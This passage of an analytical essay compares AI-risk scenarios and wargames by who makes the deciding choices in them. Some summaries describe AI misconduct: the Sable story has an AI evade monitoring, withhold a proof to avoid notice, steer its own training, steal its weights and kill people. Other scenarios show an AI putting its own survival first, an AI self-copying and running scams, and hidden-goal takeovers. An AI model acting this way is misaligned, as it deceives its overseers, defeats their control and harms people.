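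Some of these results follow from the rules. The designers built the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early, and a government that can take one major action a year will probably look slow. The rules also define winning, which gives players a reason not to stop. The refusals to delay are more interesting because the players had a real choice each time. But they had only a game to lose, and someone responsible for real lives might be more careful.

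Intelligence Rising is also meant to raise players' awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. Its designers made AI progress in the game faster than their own median estimates so that players would consider that possibility. They now say the faster pace turned out to be surprisingly accurate.

### Why there are only four teams

In a footnote, Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they tried including other kinds of actors in the early free-form games. Teams that could neither build advanced AI nor regulate it directly had few actions available and tended not to change the outcome much. They think this is why a game with so few teams can produce fairly plausible stories about such a large problem. They add that other actors matter, and that a bigger wargame should probably include many more of them.

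This is some of the best evidence that a small cast reflects who has power, because the designers started with a wider cast and narrowed it after seeing what happened. But in a free-form game, the facilitator decides what each team's actions achieve. If the facilitator thinks a strike by data centre workers would fail, it fails, and the union appears not to matter. The footnote doesn't name the extra teams, so readers can't judge whether they had a fair chance to affect the outcome.

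Dice represent some of the people who have no seat in the game. When the American government tries to nationalise a company, the facilitator may require a roll for opposition in Congress or for the company's challenge in court. Dice also settle presidential elections, after the facilitator has allowed for factors such as unemployment and foreign interference. Congress can therefore block the President, but nobody plays a senator who might introduce a different bill, so a scenario based on such a game would mention Congress only as an obstacle.

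The three facilitators acknowledge other limits in their paper. They helped design the game, ran it and wrote about it themselves, and they are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation. They filled in a record form after only 17 of the 43 games. Players tended to be young, well-educated and affluent people from Europe and North America, who were more comfortable playing Western governments than China's. Players on the Chinese team usually took safety at least as seriously as those on the American team, but that may reflect how Western players imagine China more than it reflects China itself. The game also leaves out small start-ups, except as sudden shocks, although the facilitators say such firms have produced much of the most innovative AI.

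The list of players helps show whether intended readers shape the cast. Five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement. The other 38 were for existing groups, including seven think tanks or charities, seven university courses, six student societies, four AI companies and two insurers. The list has no separate category for government bodies. The designers didn't change the roles to suit each audience, so students and insurers alike played presidents and chief executives. If the roles had been chosen to flatter the players, the insurers' games might have included a team representing insurers. The designers may still hope that the lessons reach officials, since their paper addresses policymakers.

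### The games behind AI 2027

*AI 2027* says that about 25 tabletop exercises informed it. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page gives a looser figure of more than a dozen exercises, with hundreds of participants. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have played, along with congressional staffers and journalists.

A game lasts four hours, has 8 to 14 players, and usually ends with superintelligence. It begins in April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that writes code better than any human, and China has stolen a copy. The team starts there because it considers later events much harder to predict and thinks major governments are unlikely to step in sooner. Starting so late favors players who can act within days. A legislature that needs a year to pass a law would achieve little even if it had a seat.

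In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the AI researcher Steven Adler describes playing the AI in one game. A dozen people sat around a conference table. The President and the White House chief of staff were opposite him, and the man to his left played the entire AI safety community. Each round lasted 30 minutes and represented a few months. Adler rolled dice to find out what his AI valued, and learned that it would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity.

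The roles at that table overlap with the deciders in *AI 2027*, where the President and the AIs also make important choices. The safety community had a player in Adler's game but only reacts in the published story, so a seat evidently doesn't guarantee a deciding role. The overlap is only weak evidence that the writers took their cast from the games, because the same team chose the seats and wrote the story, with the same beliefs about who would decide.

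In *forecasts vs. fiction*, Kokotajlo describes a game in which players suggested having very capable AIs design a reliable lie detector for humans, which the team hadn't thought of. Two countries that distrusted each other could then test each other's leaders every day on whether anyone was breaking a treaty, which made a treaty much easier to agree. The President also began testing people's loyalty. Many turned out to be disloyal, and a coup and a countercoup followed.

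Lie detectors would also change criminal trials, job interviews and election campaigns, among other things. The players in Kokotajlo's story used them for treaties and palace intrigue, as one would expect from people playing national leaders. Players cast as a judge, a union organiser and a newspaper editor might have found other uses. Even when an exercise produces a new idea, players explore it from the point of view of their assigned roles.

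The team considered turning the events of one game into its scenario, but instead wrote the story from scratch and used the games only for inspiration. That left it free to add characters nobody had played in the games. The whistleblower who leaks the safety team's memo might be one of them, though Kokotajlo doesn't say where that character came from.

In later games the team has tested how much the outcome depends on which government is competent and very worried about AI. In one version, the American government had these qualities, and the humans won easily by agreeing to pause. In another, China's government had them and everyone else behaved as expected, and the AIs won easily. China had less computing power and fewer allies, so it had little to offer an American government that didn't want a deal. If the game's rules represent power roughly accurately, this is a reason for *AI 2040: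 Plan A* to centre on an American president. It also shows how far the designers can determine the hero by choosing which players act sensibly.

### Exercises with serving officials

In the spring of 2025, RAND ran an exercise called Robot Insurgency four times. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that every participant played a senior member of the National Security Council, while the facilitator played the national security adviser. The participants included serving political appointees, civil servants and military officers, as well as former officials and analysts. Each session took two hours and needed no preparation.

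In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out and are spreading around the world. The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. They saw an attack by China as an act of war and wanted to move against China before it could act elsewhere, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help immediately. They thought preparing for both possibilities would be very hard.

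The authors put every player on a crisis committee because they think the effects of AGI are so uncertain that the United States will probably respond to one crisis after another rather than rely mainly on policies made in advance. If that is right, a crisis committee is a sensible group to rehearse with. But the choice makes their assumption hard to test, because no player could have passed a law before the attack. In some sessions, though, the players discussed what the country could have done beforehand.

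The players in Robot Insurgency recommend a course of action to the President, whom nobody plays. By the rule used for written scenarios, they are advisers rather than deciders, and the story never shows their influence.

Other exercises assign similar roles. *Responding to the Unknown*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes an AI crisis exercise in April 2025 in which participants played China and American bodies such as the CIA and the State Department. The Aerospace Corporation describes a game designed by the investment firm Lux Capital in which eight people, including a serving Space Force officer, played heads of AI companies or government bodies trying to stay ahead of China. In RAND's other *Infinite Potential* report, on a scenario called Two Moonshots, an American AI company asks the government for support while China runs a crash programme, and the players must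 judge whether the company's technical claims are true.

| Exercise | Seats | Who played |
|---|---|---|
| Dark Winter | National Security Council, one state governor | Mostly former senior officials |
| Intelligence Rising | Two governments, two AI companies | Mostly students, researchers, think tanks and AI companies |
| AI Futures Project's game | President, chief of staff, an AI and the AI safety community, among others | AI researchers, congressional staffers, journalists |
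| Robot Insurgency | National Security Council | Serving and former officials, analysts |
| Lux Capital's game | AI companies, government bodies | Leaders from industry, investment and the military |

The players vary much more than the roles do. Even within Robot Insurgency, all 11 players in the fourth session were current or former officials, while nine of the 12 in the third were junior analysts. All four groups asked who had carried out the attack and whether the government could shut down the affected machines. The roles and the briefing may therefore matter more than who plays them, although Smith and colleagues were looking for themes common to the sessions and would have been less likely to report differences.

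The groups' decisions also repeatedly depended on people whom no player represented. They could shut down dangerous machines only with the help of the companies that made and ran them, and they thought the best AI experts worked in the private sector. In two of the four sessions, the players stopped to ask what the public would do. At first they worried about panic, and after the second briefing they wondered how people might try to protect themselves from the AI. They could only guess, because everyone was playing one of the President's advisers.

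## Shell, GO-Science and the Centre for Future Generations: scenarios that leave the reader's decision out

Robot Insurgency gave every official a seat on a crisis committee. Planning scenarios are also written for officials and executives, but they give these readers no role in the story and leave them to work out what they would do. Writing for officials and executives is therefore not enough to put them at the centre of a story.

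### Shell and the 1973 oil crisis

Pierre Wack, a French planner, led scenario work at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell in the 1970s. He described it in 1985 in two articles for *Harvard Business Review*, beginning with *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead*. Oil companies had long planned around a single forecast, which worked well while demand for oil grew steadily. Wack wanted managers to be ready for the year when that approach stopped working.

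He adapted the idea from Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist. The planners first separate what is already bound to happen from what is still open. Wack's example of something bound to happen was flooding on the Ganges, where heavy rain on the upper river floods towns far downstream some days later. The planners then write a few stories in which the open questions turn out differently. Managers take a decision they are facing, such as whether to build a refinery, and ask how it would turn out in each story. The stories leave the refinery out, because a story in which Shell had already built it would not help managers decide whether to build it.

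Wack's first scenarios disappointed him because they combined obvious uncertainties, such as a high or low oil price, and managers learned little from them. For the 1972 scenarios, his team studied what the oil-exporting countries wanted. The countries with the largest reserves couldn't usefully spend much more income, and those that could spend it had less oil left, so hardly any exporter had both the means and a good reason to keep raising output. The team also wrote out the future most managers expected, with plentiful cheap oil, and showed that it needed three miracles: enormous new oil finds, exporters happy to drain their reserves, and no war or accident that interrupted supply.

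The exporting governments make the decisions in this story and Shell only reacts, even though Wack shaped the text heavily around the Shell managers who would read it. He believed a scenario was useless unless it changed how managers saw the world, so he fitted the message to their jobs. He warned exploration managers that they were about to lose most of their oil concessions, and refinery and tanker managers that they would soon be in a slow-growing business.

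In October 1973 war broke out in the Middle East and Arab exporters cut production. By January the official oil price had risen from about $3 a barrel to nearly $12. Wack claimed that Shell's managers recognised sooner than their competitors that the change would last, and adjusted their investments faster. In popular retellings, scenarios turned Shell from one of the weakest big oil companies into one of the strongest.

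Historians and former Shell staff have questioned how much the scenarios changed. Wack conceded that the early presentations interested managers but did not change behaviour in much of the company. Much of the favourable evidence comes from people who worked on the scenarios. Shell's good results after the crisis are weak evidence, since higher prices raised profits across the industry. Around the same time, Shell also bought half of Gulf Oil's nuclear reactor business, on which it lost heavily. The historian Jenny Andersson argues in *Ghost in a Shell* (2020) that the scenarios also helped the company influence how others pictured the future of oil. If so, managers were not the only intended readers. Wack's team seems to deserve credit for seeing the danger early, but it is much less certain that this made Shell act differently.

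### GO-Science's first edition

The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) used a similar method for AI in its *AI 2030 Scenarios*. It wrote them quickly in 2023 to feed into that November's AI Safety Summit, but didn't publish them until April 2025.

The authors started from 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five:

- how capable AI becomes
- who owns it and can use it
- how safe it is
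- how widely people use it
- how far countries cooperate

They gave each of the five uncertainties two opposite extreme outcomes, which made 32 possible worlds. They discarded combinations that made little sense, which left 13, and experts voted to choose the final five. More than 70 experts took part in the wider project.

Like the 2026 scenarios, these contain no new policy from the UK government, an approach the Government Office for Science calls "policy off". The office admits it is implausible that the government would do nothing until 2030. It also left out any mostly pleasant future, because most of its experts thought a good outcome would need government action.

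The scenario "Unpredictable Advanced AI" leaves the reader's decision as open questions. In it, programmers outside the big companies build powerful AI agents and release them to everyone. After describing what follows, it asks who is accountable for the damage and how law enforcement can keep up, but doesn't answer. A story written to persuade would probably have had a minister answer, and shown the result.

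Some of the people who do act in that scenario would be unusual decision-makers in *AI 2027*. Several well-known developers leave the big AI companies because they worry about the concentration of power, and their work speeds up the open-source breakthrough. In "AI Disrupts the Workforce", trade unions limit how many public-sector jobs AI replaces, though strikes achieve little in industries that have already automated. Neither group is shown weighing its options, but both affect the outcome more than the marchers in *AI 2027* do.

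### Asking the public

GO-Science also hired a research company, Thinks, to show the scenarios to 32 members of the public in three places. The participants first met in person and discussed how to rank safety, capability, wide use, and constraints on AI such as regulation. They then looked at summaries of the five futures and discussed how likely each seemed and what was good or bad about it. In a second workshop, online, they discussed what should happen and who should do it.

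The participants put safety first and would accept less capable AI to get it. Many preferred "AI Disappoints", in which progress is slow and investors lose interest. One liked that "society is still here, and jobs are still here". The participants thought government and regulators should make AI safe and protect jobs, because businesses wouldn't do enough on their own. The "AI 'Wild West'" scenario, with many competing AIs and a lot of crime, made some feel powerless.

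The design probably pushed people towards these answers. Participants had just read five futures in which the British government brings in no new rules and things go badly, so regulation was an obvious thing to ask for. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that the scenarios' focus on risk probably affected which risks and benefits people noticed, although participants had voiced more worry than excitement before seeing the scenarios. The office also says the exercise was smaller and faster than it would have liked.

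The participants commented on finished scenarios and did not help choose them. Several of the resulting messages are advice to policymakers on how to explain their safety measures to the public. The exercise let the public say what government should do, but the scenarios were still meant for officials to use.

### The 2026 edition

In June 2026 the Government Office for Science replaced all five scenarios with five new ones. It kept the method but added job losses as a sixth uncertainty, because the first edition had mixed up how widely people use AI with what it does to employment.

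| First edition | 2026 edition | A main change |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | AI keeps spreading through new products even as progress slows |
| AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier | More attention to the benefits of freely available AI |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Far more companies adopt AI |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, with parts of Unpredictable Advanced AI | Take-Off | The leading AI has hidden goals of its own |
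| No equivalent | Augmented Growth | AI mostly helps workers, and the economy booms |

Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty, but the scores are hard to compare across editions. Open Frontier scores 1 for capability where its predecessor scored 3, yet a 1 in the new edition still means AI much more capable than AI in mid-2026.

The new edition gives the American and Chinese governments more to do. In Take-Off, a partnership between the US government and the leading American companies controls the best AI and lets close allies use it some months later, while China nationalises its AI industry. The plot is close to that of *AI 2027*, with an arms race, an AI that hides its aims, and a leaked memo about its behaviour. But no committee votes on the AI, and the memo changes nothing. Take-Off attributes the dismissal of safety concerns to race pressures, without naming anyone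 who dismissed them.

GO-Science meant Augmented Growth to balance the gloomier futures, but the scenario seems to break the office's own rule of leaving out the government's decisions. In it, allies, "including the EU and Five Eyes nations", have agreed on safety standards for the most capable AI. The UK belongs to the Five Eyes, a five-country intelligence alliance, so the British government has apparently helped to negotiate an international agreement. AI has also transformed public services such as healthcare, which would be hard to do in Britain without the government. The first edition avoided this problem by leaving out good futures, but once the office wanted a hopeful one, it was difficult to write it without involving the government.

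The rule also weakens people who act through government. In Transformation Economy, AI is the decisive political issue, crowds protest against it and populist parties campaign against it. A real British election fought over AI could produce a new law within months, but the scenario can't include that law because it would be a UK policy. The Government Office for Science nearly acknowledges this limit. It warns that public trust could be one of the most important influences on how widely people use AI, especially if it led to significant government intervention, but notes that such intervention is out of scope. Voters can still affect the story as customers, and in Slow Burn public hostility deters some organisations from using AI.

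Officials at the Department of Health and Social Care have tried to fill in the missing decisions. They took the three scenarios with the most capable AI and reworked the uncertainties for hospitals and care homes. "Global cooperation" came to include whether the UK builds its own AI or buys it from abroad. They then tested the results in interviews with clinicians, regulators and others. The original scenarios included no new British government policies, but the department's versions differ partly in what the government chooses to do.

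### Five stories with ten endings

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, published in July 2025 as the main part of its *Advanced AI Possible Futures* project, reads much more like *AI 2027*. The Brussels think tank tells five stories chronologically, with dates, invented companies and scenes between presidents and chief executives, and gives each story two endings. It sorts the stories by whether AI speeds up its own development or improves gradually, and by whether one dominant actor controls advanced AI or several compete.

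| Story | The two endings | What separates them | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | A mild "AI winter", or a wave of cybercrime | Whether one company's giant training run succeeds | Nobody |
| Big AI | Europe has AI of its own, or depends on American companies | How far an American ban on open AI models reaches abroad, and whether a European company can compete | US President, in part |
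| Diplomacy | A working treaty, or a pause that breaks down | Whether researchers learn to control AI in time | Nobody at first; later the US President loosens the pause |
| Arms race | War over Taiwan, or an uneasy peace | Whether China invades Taiwan or blockades it | China's President |
| Take-off | Plenty for everyone, or AIs take over | Whether the AIs secretly have goals of their own | Nobody, since the AIs already have their goals |

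Heads of state make the deciding choice in two of the five stories, and the other three depend mainly on how the technology turns out. No European official decides between any of the endings. This is striking because the text comes from Brussels and, according to its press release, challenges the assumptions of "many European policymakers".

The think tank doesn't apply GO-Science's rule, and its readers act in some of the endings. In the worse ending of Big AI, the European Commission steps up enforcement of its technology laws against American companies, which threaten to leave. The Commission refuses to give way, and the companies begin pausing their services across the EU. Under the counting rule, the Commission is a decider here, because it has a real alternative and its choice has a painful result. In the better ending of Arms race, the EU helps to monitor a truce between the United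 States and China, then uses that role to win permission for advanced AI of its own. European officials therefore play important parts, but mostly after someone in Washington or Beijing has set the direction.

The public has its largest effect in Diplomacy. An AI called Nova copies itself to outside servers and makes about $140,000, mostly through scams. This frightens people, and the US President, "following his political instincts", asks American companies to pause new releases. Millions also start avoiding AI, and their concerns begin to influence European policy. All this happens before the story splits, so public pressure helps bring about the diplomacy but doesn't determine whether it works.

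### What the writers did for their readers

The two variables are a guide for readers and don't quite reflect how the stories were developed. In its account of the method, the Centre for Future Generations says it began with 25 factors and cut them to nine. Treating each as either happening or not gives 512 combinations, which the team narrowed down by judging whether they were consistent, plausible and relevant to policy.

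Public backlash was one of the 25 factors but did not make the final nine. The team defined it as more than 70 per cent of American, European and Chinese citizens wanting to shut down AI progress completely. They left it out because a backlash would act mainly through other factors, such as by making a treaty more likely. This is a reasonable way to avoid counting the same influence twice. But it kept the treaty and removed the public anger that might cause it, so the method already favoured governments when the team began writing the scenarios.

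The team's treatment of open models, which anyone can download and run, is better evidence that readers shaped the text. The Centre for Future Generations says it left out futures in which powerful open models cause no large-scale harm because misuse matters more for policy decisions and the team wanted a manageable number of scenarios, "not because it is unlikely". By Collier's standards this is close to a smoking gun, since the writers dropped a future they considered plausible because it was less useful to their readers. It doesn't show that they chose who decides in the scenarios to suit those readers.

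Kokotajlo and Lifland, who worked on *AI 2027*, also advised on the scenarios, and the think tank names Kokotajlo's 2021 story as an inspiration. Like *AI 2027*, Arms race has a secret American project known to only 200 people, and Chinese spies who steal an AI with an insider's help. The shared contacts may well explain these similarities, but not why so many of the Brussels stories branch on a technical result while *AI 2027* branches on a committee vote.

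### Form, purpose and power

These cases show that writers do not always put the officials or executives they address at the centre of the story, which rules out the simplest version of the explanation. Wack wrote for oil executives but had the governments of oil-exporting countries make the decisions. GO-Science wrote for British officials but deliberately gave them no power to introduce policy in its scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations wrote for European policymakers but made the endings depend on Americans, Chinese leaders and luck.

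A scenario's form seems to affect whether anyone is shown making decisions. GO-Science mostly describes the state of the world in 2030 under six headings, so it shows few choices by anyone. The Centre for Future Generations narrates events in sequence, so someone in the story has to order the blockade.

A scenario's purpose explains better than its audience whether the person who decides in the story is the reader. *AI 2040: Plan A* and the GO-Science scenarios both address governments, but Plan A recommends a policy, so its story needs a president who adopts it. The GO-Science scenarios are meant for testing policies, so they leave the policy out. The planning scenarios still revolve around the official's decision, but the official makes it in a workshop rather than in the story.

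The writers' beliefs about power could also explain why some of these scenarios leave out the reader's decisions. Shell couldn't set the exporters' output, and Brussels can't stop a war over Taiwan, so honest writers might have given both a small part whatever they wanted from their readers. GO-Science offers the clearest evidence that the scenarios' purpose mattered, because it explains why it left the government out, though it also warns against overstating any single government's influence. Planning scenarios for White House staff would be a better test. If those left out the President's decisions too, it would be hard to explain that by a belief that presidents are weak.

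### What the method costs

A scenario without a main character is less vivid than one with a president facing a terrible choice, and GO-Science seems to have noticed this. It illustrated its first edition with AI-generated comic pictures, including one of a worried police officer looking at crime figures. *AI 2027* had reached the US Vice President within weeks. GO-Science says departments have used its scenarios widely and regularly ask for them, which may matter more than one famous reader. But its health case study describes how officials ran the exercise and doesn't mention any policy that changed as a result.

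Planning scenarios also leave their readers more work. An official who finishes the GO-Science scenarios still has to pick a policy, test it against all five and decide which failures matter, whereas a reader of Plan A already knows what its authors want. Neither GO-Science nor the Brussels team says how likely each future is, so a busy reader can treat the most comfortable one as the most probable.

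The Brussels team tried to restore some of the urgency by campaigning alongside its scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations' *‘Business-as-usual’ AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis*, the press release for the project, calls for "immediate, coordinated action". It asks governments for more technical expertise, faster policymaking and better foresight, which is the think tank's own line of work. These requests are modest, and none depends on a particular ending. But a reader who knows that the writers want urgent action has some reason to ask which calmer futures they left out, such as one in which open models are harmless.

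## Scenarios for forum readers, investors and the general public

If writers put officials in charge of a story because officials will read it, stories for other readers should put other people in charge. Three scenarios can be used to check this. Daniel Kokotajlo posted one on a forum almost four years before *AI 2027*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares included one in a book for the general public, and a small investment research firm wrote one for investors.

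### Kokotajlo's forum post

Kokotajlo (2021) wrote *What 2026 looks like* for people who already thought a lot about AI. He posted it on 6 August 2021 on LessWrong, where many AI safety researchers discuss their work. He was then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that wanted a collection of such stories for its strategy discussions. He hoped readers would comment to help him with the later years, and write stories of their own. He also quoted Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who had wanted someone to write a trajectory giving world GDP for every year. Kokotajlo comments on GDP in 2024 and 2026 (AI has no visible effect on it in either), so at least one reader's wishes may have influenced what he included.

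In the story, companies build ever better chatbots. By 2024 the United States and China are using export controls and tariffs to fight over computer chips. Russia uses AI to produce more online propaganda cheaply, and American political campaigns use AI trained on data about which messages change people's minds. By 2026 the internet has split into four territories, run by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. Most people stay in one territory and adopt its opinions. Western politicians are shaped by the same environment, so their governments are close to paralysed, and their rules against AI propaganda are patchy and often badly enforced.

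Under the counting rule, this story has no clear decider. It never branches, and nobody's choice settles how it ends. The closest candidates are the users, executives and employees who all have some influence over what AIs tell hundreds of millions of people. Users ask chatbots about their feelings and politics, screenshots of offensive answers spread, and the companies retrain the chatbots. Some chief executives try to stop their AIs from saying anything that might encourage higher taxes or regulation. Many employees resist, and the executives win some of these battles and lose others. The American President appears only in a passing reference to "Harris' election".

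Presidents and company heads make most of the important choices in *AI 2027* and *AI 2040: Plan A*, so Kokotajlo's cast changed as his readership grew to include officials. This fits the idea that readers shape the cast, but a lot else changed too. He wrote the 2021 story alone, whereas his later co-authors included Thomas Larsen, who had worked on AI policy in Washington. The AIs in the 2021 story are also much weaker, making silly mistakes that people quickly correct, and a president has no emergency to deal with.

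The biggest difference is probably that *What 2026 looks like* stops in 2026, while nearly all the decisions that matter in *AI 2027* come in 2027. Kokotajlo later commented under the earlier story that AIs take over in his unfinished draft of the 2027 chapter, and that he stopped because he found takeover difficult and confusing to write about. That draft would be a much better comparison with *AI 2027*. If a president hesitates at the crucial moment in it, Kokotajlo was already giving officials that role when he wrote for a forum. He may not have been, because in a reply about how soon advanced AI could surround the sun with solar collectors, he wrote that governments "probably won't have much of a say in the matter". But humans might have lost control by that stage anyway.

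Kokotajlo also wrote a scenario at OpenAI that he never published. In *forecasts vs. fiction*, he told Jasmine Sun that writing it made him realise that companies a few months behind the leader would start calling for regulation and transparency because they were no longer winning. So rival companies were already making strategic choices in his stories before he left OpenAI and founded the AI Futures Project. This fits the idea that writers cast the people they know at least as well as it fits the idea that he was writing for Washington.

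Kokotajlo may also have learned from the parts of the 2021 story that failed. In 2026 he reviewed it with Clara Collier for *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview in the magazine *Asterisk*. Much of it had held up, including the fight over chips and the arrival of AI assistants in 2026. The divided internet mostly hadn't happened. He had expected people on the right to leave for their own platforms, but "what happened instead was Elon bought Twitter". He also thought he had probably given too much weight to market forces when predicting the personalities companies would give their chatbots.

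If one billionaire's purchase upsets a forecaster's prediction about millions of users, the forecaster has a legitimate reason to give powerful individuals bigger roles in the next scenario. Musk bought Twitter in 2022, early enough to influence *AI 2027*, though Kokotajlo doesn't say that it did.

### The Sable story

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, and Soares is its president. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, came out in September 2025 from Little, Brown, a mainstream publisher. The middle part tells a story in which an AI called Sable kills everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares offer only the ending as a prediction. They compare the story to a game against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, in which anyone can predict that the program will win but not which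 moves it will make.

SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes how a company called Galvanic has its AI, Sable, work overnight on hard mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had proved when the book appeared. Within an hour, Sable is thinking in a way Galvanic's monitoring can't follow. It knows the company will train later versions on whatever reasoning succeeds that night, so it repeats certain thoughts while solving the problems. It leaves the Riemann hypothesis unproved to avoid attracting attention. In the morning, the pleased engineers run the training and unknowingly build Sable's plan into its future versions.

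Galvanic then sells Sable to other companies, where the copies begin to coordinate. They steal the file that contains Sable and run it on 2,000 chips of their own. Sable makes money, befriends lonely people and sabotages rival AI projects. Later it designs a virus that gives people 12 kinds of cancer, and humanity devotes all its AI chips to running a version of Sable that can work out cures. A tenth of the world's population dies within six months, and robots gradually take over the work. Three years after leaving Galvanic, Sable learns how to redesign itself, becomes a superintelligence and no longer needs people.

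Sable is the only character that clearly makes decisions. It compares several strategies, withholds a proof and chooses when to act. Galvanic's engineers train and release it, but in SuperSummary's account they never see a reason to do otherwise, and the authorities understand the virus only after it has spread around the world. At one point Yudkowsky and Soares switch to the second person and cast the reader as a patient whose AI doctor has found cancer. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, told his readers that the fate of the world rested on them and their friends.

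They did adjust one character with readers in mind, making the company Galvanic about as cautious as they thought realistic. *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?*, a page on the book's website, explains that if the company had taken no precautions, readers might have felt that Sable succeeded only because the authors were cynical about AI companies.

The choice to make Galvanic careful is close to conclusive evidence that thinking about readers changed how much a human decision matters in the story. If Galvanic had been reckless, readers could have concluded that a better chief executive would have saved everyone. Making the company careful makes that conclusion harder to reach, so the human decision matters less. The galaxy auction that the Plan A team moved out of its main text did not affect how much a human choice matters.

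Some of their other reasons are practical. On the book's website, they say they picked the setup because it was "plausible and easy to write". In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they say they chose an especially slow and comprehensible version, since Sable could plausibly have become a superintelligence almost immediately. They also considered a story with more careful people. According to *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, that story would have involved a much smarter AI escaping later, which is harder to write. The delay also wouldn't have mattered in the long run "unless humanity stops".

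Yudkowsky and Soares ask governments everywhere to halt work on superintelligence, and ask ordinary readers to press for this by contacting their representatives or joining a march. In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, they also mention smaller steps, such as making DNA laboratories check that they aren't producing anything dangerous. In SuperSummary's account of the story, no government or citizen does any of these things.

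The story's characters therefore don't match the people urged to act, which makes sense in a warning. The book's main concern is whether anyone should build such an AI at all, and Galvanic has already built it before the story starts. A president who could still switch Sable off halfway through would weaken the case for stopping beforehand. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander recalls asking MIRI why he should fund it instead of rivals with more impressive staff or spokespeople, and MIRI answered "moral clarity". A second, happier ending like the one in *AI 2027* would have made the book's message less clear.

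Yudkowsky's pessimism about human choices also predates the book. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reports that in April 2022 he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", since humanity wasn't going to learn to control AI or even try very hard. The post was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, but it suggests that he didn't take decisions away from humans in the book just to suit the general public.

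When MIRI's staff write about policy, governments again make the decisions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, begins with the book's warning and proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, which would be the first members of its executive council. The coalition would ban training an AI with more than 10²⁴ calculations and monitor training above 10²². Any group of more than 16 top-end AI chips would have to be kept at a monitored site. Sixteen such chips together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

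No humans decide what happens in the book, while the treaty proposal depends on two governments. Different beliefs about AI probably don't explain this, since both texts come from the same organisation and share its view of the danger. Their intended readers might explain it, but the proposal is a recommendation, and a treaty needs governments to sign it no matter who reads the draft.

### The 2028 crisis

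Citrini Research published *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS* on 22 February 2026 as a memo to investors dated 30 June 2028. eFinancialCareers' *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI* names its authors as James van Geelen, who runs the firm, and Alap Shah, an AI entrepreneur and investor. Shah contributed the idea, and Citrini wrote the text. Van Geelen and Shah call it "a scenario, not a prediction".

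In the memo, AI has done everything its supporters hoped by June 2028, but American unemployment is 10.2 per cent and share prices have fallen 38 per cent from their October 2026 peak. Companies have replaced office workers with AI and spent part of the savings on more AI. The workers who lost their jobs spend less, so other companies sell less and cut their own staff. In one example, a company that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI. Its AI budget has quadrupled, but its total costs have fallen from $105 million to $90 million. Because AI saves companies money in this way, weak demand doesn't slow their spending on it, whereas in an ordinary recession weak demand would slow the building of new factories.

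The damage then spreads through finance. Software firms that charge per user sell fewer licences as their customers employ fewer people. AI agents shop around for the cheapest delivery and avoid card fees of 2 to 3 per cent. Software companies default on loans, some of which life insurers had funded with ordinary people's savings. The scenario ends with the question of whether well-paid professionals can keep paying their mortgages.

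Thousands of companies make choices in this story, but none clearly decides what happens. Van Geelen and Shah present each company's decision to cut jobs as rational and practically forced, asking what else a threatened firm could do: "Sit still and die slower?" If one firm refused, the others would carry on. State insurance regulators come closer, because their tighter rules push insurers to raise money or sell assets in a falling market, but the crisis is well under way by then. Protesters block the entrances to Anthropic's and OpenAI's offices for three weeks, which gets a lot of media coverage but changes nothing else.

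The memo ends with the most important choice still open. The administration is considering payments to displaced workers, funded partly by a tax on AI computing, and a more radical bill would give the public a share of AI's profits. Politicians argue about both as a presidential election approaches. An official might want to know what would happen if either proposal passed, but the memo doesn't describe that.

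Investors mostly appear as people who misunderstand what is happening. They debate whether software shares have hit bottom while the problem spreads to the rest of the economy. The last lines return to February 2026 and say that investors still have time to check which of their holdings depend on assumptions that won't last. They also say that society still has time to be proactive, but not how. As in Shell's oil scenarios, the reader's own decision is not part of the story.

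### What the market did

On the Monday after the memo came out, shares in nine companies it named fell sharply. DoorDash, American Express, KKR and Blackstone fell at least 6 per cent, and Uber, Mastercard, Visa, Capital One and Apollo fell at least 4 per cent, according to Vlastelica and Ford's Bloomberg report, *Taleb, Citrini fuel AI scare trade*. IBM fell 13 per cent, its worst day since 2000.

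There was other bad news that day besides the memo. Anthropic had announced that its coding tool could help modernise COBOL, an old programming language that runs mainly on IBM machines, which explains IBM's fall much better than the memo does. The investor Nassim Taleb had warned of bankruptcies among software companies. Fears about AI had also been pushing shares down for weeks. City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off* also concluded that the memo wasn't the sole cause, and Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) said only that the fall may have been "partly caused" by a work of fiction.

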